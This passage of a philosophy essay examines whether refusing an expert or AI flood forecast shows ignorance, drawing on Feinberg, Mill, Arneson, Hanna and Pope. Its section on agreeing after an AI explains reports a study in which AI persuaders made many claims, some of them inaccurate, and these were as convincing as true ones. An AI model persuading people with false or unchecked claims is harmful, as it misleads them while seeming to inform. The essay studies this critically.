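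In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion" and argued that people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person after seeing them make the same mistake.

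Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible, since most people in the later experiments had not just watched the algorithm fail. Researchers measure the weight that someone gives to advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

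The doubters in the flood example gave the forecast of 40 per cent a weight of one half when they raised their estimate from 10 per cent to 25. A voter who adopts the forecast gives it a weight of one, whether she studied the reasoning or just copied the number.

In an experiment published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had nearly a thousand people answer forecasting questions with help from a language model. They instructed one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People who used either version made more accurate forecasts than a control group that used a weaker model. People who benefit even from an assistant designed to reason badly may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

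### Agreeing after an AI explains

An AI system can discuss a forecast with a doubter for as long as she likes. AI is very good at changing people's minds whether or not what it tells them is true, so if she comes to accept the forecast, that does not necessarily mean she was ignorant before and understands now.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes in the first experiment. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They helped choose the topics, had time to prepare, and could win up to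 £1,000. This is how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

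The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, so it is poor evidence that a person is better informed.

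These participants were paid volunteers exchanging written messages with strangers, so the effects could be smaller among people who don't want to have the conversation. The AI systems also differed widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that an accurate system might leave people better informed.

Suppose the council lets an AI system explain the flood forecast to everyone who voted to build, and half of them change their minds. An equally persuasive system hired by the developer might have talked just as many people out of heeding the warning. In neither case could anyone infer from the changed votes that those people now understand the river. Nor can the council infer that the people who still want to build failed to follow the explanation.

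Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants may have learned something and later forgotten it. But a town that voted the day after talking to an AI might choose differently if it voted a year later, even if the forecast hadn't changed.

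## Can the refusal itself be evidence of ignorance?

A refusal can be evidence of ignorance, because people who have not taken in a warning are more likely to go against it. How strong the evidence is depends on how often informed people also refuse, which officials can't find out by assuming that informed people agree. Officials who assume this will treat every refusal as ignorance and leave people free only to do what the experts advise.

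### The collapse argument

The danger for soft paternalism can be set out in four steps:

1. Others may override a people's choice for its own good only if the choice is uninformed.
2. A people that refuses an expert forecast shows, by refusing, that its choice is uninformed.
3. So only a people that agrees with the forecast makes an informed choice.
4. So the people is free only to agree.

Step 1 is soft paternalism. Step 2 is close to Feinberg's view of Richard Roe and to the belief requirement that the Court of Appeal rejected in Sudiksha Thirumalesh's case. Anyone who accepts both steps is a hard paternalist in practice, because they can describe as ignorant almost anyone a hard paternalist would call unwise.

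The conclusion is slightly too strong. A voter who believes the flood forecast but still prefers the riverside has rejected only the recommendation, so the argument doesn't make her ignorant. It leaves people free to choose as they like once they agree about the chance of a flood. But a vote to build doesn't show whether the voter doubts the forecast or accepts the risk because she loves the river. An official who treats every such vote as disbelief will also override the voters who believe the forecast.

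Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by giving up soft paternalism. They either allow overriding some informed choices, as Arneson would, or protect ignorant choices as well. A soft paternalist can do neither, so she has to deny that refusing a forecast shows ignorance, while allowing that it may be some evidence of it.

### How strong is the evidence?

Imagine a town of 1,000 voters in which 30 per cent have not taken in the warning. Of those 300 people, 80 per cent refuse it, which makes 240. Of the 700 informed voters, 40 per cent refuse it, which makes 280. There are then 520 refusers, and 240 of them, or 46 per cent, are uninformed. In general, if u is the share of voters who are uninformed, a the share of them who refuse, and b the share of informed voters who refuse, the chance that a refuser is uninformed is

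ua / [ua + (1 − u)b].

An observer who knew nothing about a voter would put the chance that she was uninformed at 30 per cent. Learning that she refused raises it to 46 per cent, so the refusal is evidence, but most refusers still knew what they were refusing. The result depends heavily on b:

| Share of informed voters who refuse | Chance that a refuser is uninformed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30% |
| 40% | 46% |
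| 5% | 87% |
| None, because "informed" means "accepts the forecast" | 100% |

If informed and uninformed voters refuse equally often, a refusal is no evidence of what the voter knows. If only 5 per cent of informed voters refuse, it is strong evidence of ignorance. The 100 per cent in the last row results from defining "informed" as "accepts the forecast". An official who used that definition would get the same figure even if all 1,000 voters had read the hydrologists' report, because the definition counts everyone who refuses as uninformed.

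An official who relies on the 5 per cent row may be making a milder version of the same mistake. He might have reached that figure by testing what voters know and counting how many of the informed refused. Or he might have reasoned that hardly anyone who understood such a good forecast would go against it, which uses his own confidence in the forecast as evidence about other people's minds. In the earlier electorate of 100, all 10 unwarned voters and 42 of the 90 warned ones voted to build, so the chance that a refuser had missed the warning was 10 in 52, or 19 per cent. An official who assumed that only 5 per cent of the warned voters would refuse would have put it at 69 per cent.

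Software could make the mistake harder to see. If a company trained a model to identify uninformed voters, and labelled voters "informed" when they agreed with the forecast, the model would detect disagreement, but its output might still look like a measurement of knowledge.

### A test that a sceptic can pass

To estimate b properly, officials need a forecast-neutral test, which checks whether people are informed without requiring them to accept the forecast. The law already makes some freedoms depend on knowledge. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) gives the example of driving licences, which restrict driving on public roads to people with a basic understanding of the rules. Under the European Union's MiFID II law, investors must prove some experience or knowledge of financial markets before firms can offer them certain products. Learner drivers can pass their test even if they disagree with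 the speed limit, and investors can meet the requirement even if they expect the bank's economists to be wrong about next year.

The council could test whether voters understood the warning by asking what chance of a flood the hydrologists announced, over what period, on what condition, and for what main reason. A doubter can answer "40 per cent over thirty years, if we build" and add that she puts the chance at 10 per cent. The council should test a sample of voters on both sides, because in the town of 1,000, 60 of the 480 people who accepted the warning had not understood it either, and testing only those who rejected it would miss them.

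The best objection is that such a test is too easy. Suppose that this time the host tells Feinberg's man at breakfast that the shaker contains arsenic. The man repeats the warning word for word, decides it is a joke and reaches for the eggs. He passes the test, yet nearly everyone would still knock the plate away. A soft paternalist can reply that the test may include facts that somebody can check, as by analysing the powder, but not a probability such as 40 per cent, which nobody can find by analysing a river. This seems the right distinction, but a soft paternalist who accepts it will sometimes have to watch people suffer a harm because they understood an excellent forecast and wrongly disbelieved it.

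People can also abuse a test. States in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and officials had wide discretion over who passed. The town should therefore use its test to decide whether voters need more information, and never to decide whose vote counts. The agency or AI system that made the forecast should not write the questions.

### Correcting beliefs about the forecaster

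A forecaster's record is a fact that people can check. A voter who says that an AI system is "always wrong about floods" is making an ordinary mistake if a university has found that, of the 500 towns the system gave a 40 per cent chance of flooding, 205 did flood. A soft paternalist may correct that mistake. Correcting her is less demanding than requiring her to believe the forecast, since she could accept the record and still argue that her town is different.

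But she may not believe the correction, and may say the university invented its count. If the official produces an audit, she may doubt the auditor. If he shows her the auditor's licence, she may ask who pays the licensing body. If her disbelief counts as ignorance at any of these points, the collapse returns one level up, because she is then free to doubt the forecast only if she trusts the auditor. If it never counts as ignorance, the official can keep offering corrections forever and never be able to say that she is now informed.

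One way to end the regress is to let her check for herself. The system could publish daily forecasts of the water level at the town bridge, where anyone can read the gauge. After a few months she would have a record that didn't depend on anyone's word, like the astronomers' eclipses in Goldman's example. However, a record of short-range forecasts is weak evidence of how well the system forecasts the next thirty years. Another way is to agree on a procedure in which doubters help choose who presents the evidence, that person presents it once, and the official then stops. This doesn't guarantee that anyone learns anything, but it settles when the official has done enough.

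She might also refuse to look at the gauge. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that people who are responsible for their own ignorance pose a dilemma for soft paternalists. If such people count as uninformed, officials may override anyone who throws away a leaflet, but if they don't, officials must let someone who didn't bother to read a label drink poison. Ignorance can also be deliberate, as when a person declines the results of a genetic test. Taylor quotes a remark, apparently Hanna's, that calling such a person's decision less autonomous "would imply that one can never voluntarily choose not to inform oneself".

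### A pause to inform

Soft paternalists would usually rather delay a choice than forbid it. The town could require by law six months of public hearings and a second vote before a vote to build takes effect. The second vote would stand, whatever the result.

Feinberg defended something similar for motorcyclists. He thought a law requiring helmets would be hard paternalism, but that the state could require riders to take a safety course and then let them decide about the helmet. Hanna attacks this compromise in the 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*. According to Cohen's review, Hanna offers Feinberg two ways to describe the course. Either the state may impose it because it is good for riders who don't want it, in which case there is nothing especially wrong with paternalism, or the state may not impose it, because riders have a right to decide the conditions under which they choose.

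Feinberg could answer that the course protects riders who don't know the danger, and that the state has to stop everyone until it finds out which riders those are, as Mill's officer stops the walker. This answer is weak when an experienced rider has to sit through three days of lessons. Letting her take the final exam on the first morning would remove most of the burden. It would not satisfy a rider who knows the facts and objects to having to prove it. In her case Hanna seems to be right, though the interference would then be very slight.

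Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her ability to manage her own affairs, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. A council might meet all three conditions if it sent condescending explanations only to the streets that voted to build.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, takes the more common view that reasoning with people is not paternalistic. He thinks a paternalist substitutes her own judgement for someone else's, whereas a person who hears an argument still judges it for herself. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and treats persuasion, at least on moral matters, as an essential way of recognising that others can reason. But a council can respect voters' ability to weigh an argument and still insult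 them by assuming they had no argument of their own. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's article, agrees with him that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but says the wrong lies in going against the person's will. On that view, a town can complain about a briefing if it asked the council to stop, but not if it asked for the briefing.

Bondy (2024) replies to Tsai that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is "epistemically" paternalistic, which roughly means interfering with someone's inquiry to improve what she believes or knows. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock considers whether such an improvement is valuable because it contributes to the person's wellbeing or simply as knowledge, and she thinks the two answers lead to a dilemma. In the town's case, if the council holds the hearings to make people safer, it is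 acting for their welfare like any other paternalist, but if it only wants them to know more about rivers, that hardly justifies delaying their vote for six months.

Sending every household the same briefing would address much of Tsai's worry, because it would not single out the refusers. The council should also judge the briefing by how many people can pass the neutral test afterwards. Counting changed minds instead would reward an AI system for persuading people, even if they had learned nothing.

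The pause also has to end. If the town votes again only when it refuses, and each new vote has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance for reasons unrelated to knowledge, the chance that it accepts at least once in five further votes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With enough votes, acceptance is almost certain, so the council would have left the town free only to agree, even without calling anyone ignorant.

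### Permission given in advance

A people might also authorise interference before it knows what it will want. On Feinberg's account, as Arneson presents it, a person's voluntary commitment can rightfully limit her later choices. Cholbi similarly holds that interference isn't paternalistic if the person has consented to it. In a quiet year, the town could pass a law that freezes building permits for two years whenever an audited forecast puts the risk of a flood above 30 per cent. If a later majority wants to build, the official who enforces the freeze can rely on the law without claiming anything about what that majority knows, so the collapse argument doesn't apply.

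The main objection is that a town isn't one person. Twenty years later, many of the voters will be people who never agreed to the law, and a person's authority over her own future does not give her authority over her neighbours' children. If a simple majority can repeal the law, a determined town can repeal it and then build, so the freeze only delays building. If no majority can repeal it, voters who have since died still govern the living. Most constitutions compromise by making some laws slow or difficult to change, and a permit freeze could work the same way.

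Officials may also be tempted to examine refusals more closely than grants of power. A vote to let an AI system block building permits can be as ignorant as a vote to build despite its warning. Voters might have heard that the system does well in forecasting tournaments without knowing that nobody had tested it on thirty-year conditional forecasts. Anyone who asks whether the people who rejected the warning understood it should also ask whether the people who gave the system its authority understood how well it had been tested.

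### When the harm is nearly certain

Mill let his officer act when the harm was certain, and a refusal is indeed more revealing when the harm is nearly certain. If the hydrologists put the chance of a flood at 99 per cent, a voter who believes them should build by the river only if being there is worth more to her than 99 per cent of what a flood would destroy, and few people value a riverside that much.

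A voter also needs much stronger doubt to reject a forecast of 99 per cent than one of 40 per cent. With a base rate of 10 per cent, she stays below the threshold of 30 per cent if she gives the 40 per cent forecast a weight of less than two-thirds. She has to give the 99 per cent forecast a weight of less than about 22 per cent. So fewer informed people will refuse the higher forecast. If only 1 per cent of them do, the chance that a refuser in the town of 1,000 is uninformed rises to 97 per cent.

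This still leaves seven informed refusers, and Feinberg would protect them. On his view, as Malm (2005) describes it in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy*, the state may not coerce a competent person for her own good when her conduct is voluntary and concerns only herself. The size of the harm affects how sure we must be that her choice is voluntary, but once we are sure, the harm gives the state no reason to interfere.

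The 99 per cent figure is also a forecast. A voter who distrusts the hydrologists does not agree that the harm is nearly certain, so an official who cites that certainty is relying on the claim she disputes. This changes if she can see from her window that water is already coming over the embankment. Near-certainty is a good reason to hold someone back for a moment, as Mill thought, but it supports interfering for longer only where people can check it without trusting the forecaster.

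### An AI that predicts regret

A voter who believes the flood forecast can still say that the river is worth the risk. An AI system might seem to remove that freedom by predicting that she will regret her vote. Experts could then forecast her values as well as the flood, and she would be ignorant if she disagreed with them about what she values.

Feinberg's theory rules out this argument. As Arneson stresses, Feinberg judges whether a choice is voluntary by the chooser's state when she makes it. A person can therefore take up smoking voluntarily even if she expects to regret it, and a loan contract is not void just because the borrower will later think it foolish. An interference is no less paternalistic now if the person would later approve of it. If the present self has authority over the future self, it keeps that authority even when someone accurately predicts what the future self will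 think.

A prediction of regret may still point to a mistake that the voter is making today. For example, the system may predict that people will regret building because their insurance will double in price, which they can learn before they vote. But if it predicts regret because they will be older and more cautious, they are not missing any fact about the river. The council should therefore find out why the system predicts regret and tell the voters.

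The predicted rate of regret can easily mislead. Suppose the system predicts that 45 per cent of the people who vote to build will regret it. If the chance of a flood is 40 per cent and nearly everyone regrets building after a flood, most of the 45 per cent just reflects the flood forecast. People also regret sensible risks that turn out badly. And if 35 per cent would regret moving uphill, the difference between the two choices is only 10 percentage points.

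*Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) offers a possible defence of using such predictions. It argues that interference is easier to justify when it protects what a person's "true or ideal self" values, especially if she could come to recognise that self's authority. The people's later regret might then show what its better-informed self would want. But people change for bad reasons as well as good ones, and later approval may be a product of the interference. A town that officials moved uphill might be glad of it in thirty years only because its residents had got used to living there. Voters would also find it very hard to argue with a system that claimed to speak for their ideal selves.

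### Is it more honest to be a hard paternalist?

Thaddeus Mason Pope, an American lawyer and philosopher, thinks Feinberg, the leading soft paternalist, had already begun to blur the line between soft and hard paternalism. Feinberg held that hard paternalism is never justified because soft paternalism can support every reasonable restriction. In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005), Pope replies that this argument seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. He wants governments to state their real reasons so that other people can criticise those reasons.

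Pope (2004) observes in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* that hard paternalism is morally controversial and soft paternalism isn't, so people who confuse them will apply the wrong standard of justification. An official can be tempted to stretch the word "uninformed" to cover the town's refusal, because he then has to show only that voters lacked some information. If he admits that they were informed, he has to explain why he may overrule them anyway.

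Pope (2003), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, lists what that explanation would need. The restriction must protect people from significant harm, be very likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes and be no more restrictive than necessary. There must be no morally preferable, less restrictive alternative available, such as soft paternalism. The people restricted must have either little interest in the freedom they lose or an irrational attachment to it. There must also be strong evidence that all these conditions are met.

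A veto of the town's scheme would probably not meet Pope's conditions. A people has a large interest in deciding where it lives, and nothing so far suggests that this interest is irrational. The council could also try a pause first. A soft paternalism that treats disbelief as ignorance would allow the veto at once, so Pope's conditions are stricter.

According to Pope, Feinberg later conceded to his critics that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though they are rarely, if ever, strong enough to override a person's autonomy.

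Hanna would drop the distinction. He thinks that advancing a person's interests always counts in favour of an intervention, and that others may intervene when doing so serves her best interests overall and wrongs nobody else. Her ignorance then doesn't matter in itself. If others may stop an ill-informed choice, they may also stop an otherwise similar informed one, as long as stopping it does as much good. On this view the collapse argument is harmless, because nobody needs to prove that the town is ignorant before overruling it.

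But officials who follow Hanna must know what is best for the town, including what the riverside is worth to it. In *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, Edmundson (2005) makes a related objection, that Arneson's view requires an "ideal-regarding" idea of people's interests. On such an idea, something can presumably be in a person's interest even though she doesn't want it. Edmundson allows that Arneson's view may be worth accepting anyway. The idea would be easier to accept for a man about to throw his life away over a disappointment than for townspeople who would rather live by their river.

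### The hardest case

Now suppose that a people votes to build even though the AI system forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a flood. A flood would cause a loss of 100 units, and moving uphill would cost 30 units. The people agrees that the system's record is excellent and that its designers share the people's values. It knows of nothing that makes its own case exceptional.

This refusal is hard to call ignorance, since these voters would pass any neutral test and have no false beliefs about the forecaster. Before calling it irrational, an observer should check that any actual voter holds all these views, because each view can have majority support even when no single voter holds them all. In the town of 100, one majority believed the forecast and another thought it worth heeding if true, yet a majority voted to build, and every voter was consistent.

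If individual voters do hold all these views, some of them may accept the record and still put the town's own risk at 10 per cent. Those voters are reasoning badly, because if all 500 towns with a 40 per cent forecast had made the same claim, they would have expected about 50 floods in total, and the voters agree that there were 205. A town that can't name any difference between itself and the others has no reason to expect better luck. Feinberg counts mistaken reasoning among the things that make a choice less voluntary, so a soft paternalist may point out the error. She should be careful about going further, because the voters have the evidence and have drawn a poor conclusion from it. If every poor conclusion counted as a defect, little would be left of the right to make unwise decisions.

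Other voters may believe the 40 per cent forecast and build anyway. They give up 10 units on average, so either they get something in return or they are making a mistake. The most obvious possible benefit is self-rule. Cohen uses William Glod's work to describe a person who does not want to fail but would rather be free to fail than have others stop her from making the relevant choices. Cohen finds this view reasonable.

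However, Glod's person objects to coercion, and nobody is coercing the town. It can follow the forecast freely and remain just as self-governing. Her view gives others a strong reason not to override the refusal, but it explains less well why the town refused. It explains more if the voters fear that always following the system would turn their votes into a formality. They might then give up 10 units to stay in the habit of deciding, as someone might walk to work to stay fit even though the bus is quicker.

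An observer can test whether voters are accepting a loss for the sake of self-rule by asking what would change their vote. Voters who would accept an average loss of up to 15 units should build when the probability is 40 per cent but move when it is 50, because building would then lose them 20 more units on average than moving. They should also accept the same plan more readily if their own council thought of it first. If neither the probability nor the source makes a difference, the value they place on self-rule probably doesn't explain their vote. They may be stubborn, or may care about something that nobody has asked about.

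Strictly, a people that values self-rule does not share all the system's values, unless the designers also took self-rule into account. If they did, and moving was still the better choice, then valuing self-rule doesn't explain the refusal either. The remaining possibility is that the people understands its choice, agrees that it is a mistake and makes it anyway. Arneson describes an individual version of this case, the Pouting Young Adult. Tom wants to die because he is so upset by a disappointment, which might be as minor as losing a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. He knows he would get over it, and he isn't mentally ill. Feinberg's principles imply that Tom has a right to kill himself, and Arneson thinks a theory with that implication has gone badly wrong.

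Many people will agree with Arneson about Tom. But Tom is missing no information, so whoever stops him is acting as a hard paternalist.

### Asking again and overriding

Asking voters to reconsider requires much weaker evidence than overruling them, because a second vote takes little effort and leaves the decision with them. If 46 per cent of those who refused have probably not taken in the warning, a briefing and another vote are well worthwhile. It is also well worth asking voters why they refused if they accept every premise but give no reason.

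A veto based on the same 46 per cent would overrule 280 informed people to protect 240 uninformed ones. At 87 per cent, it would still overrule 35 informed people to protect the same 240. The percentage doesn't show which voters are uninformed, but asking them can. So as long as there is time to ask, it is hard to see how a soft paternalist could justify a veto by the percentage alone. She would need direct evidence that particular voters still failed a neutral test after the briefing, and that there were enough of them to change the result. Even then, if there is a better way to inform them, she should prefer trying it to a veto.

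When there is no time to find out whether each person rejecting a forecast understands the risk, an official may have to act on the percentage who don't. Mill makes a similar exception in On Liberty, where a man may be stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. If a river is rising tonight, police can close the road to the flood plain even though half the drivers may know the risk. Once the police find out which drivers know it, they should let those drivers through, at least if nobody will have to rescue them.

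In the hardest case, the council may ask the townspeople once more, because people who refuse advice they have every reason to follow may have misunderstood the question. If they give the same answer, the council has no ignorance left to correct. An official who then blocks the scheme for the town's own good has to defend hard paternalism, and his only argument is an average saving of 10 units.
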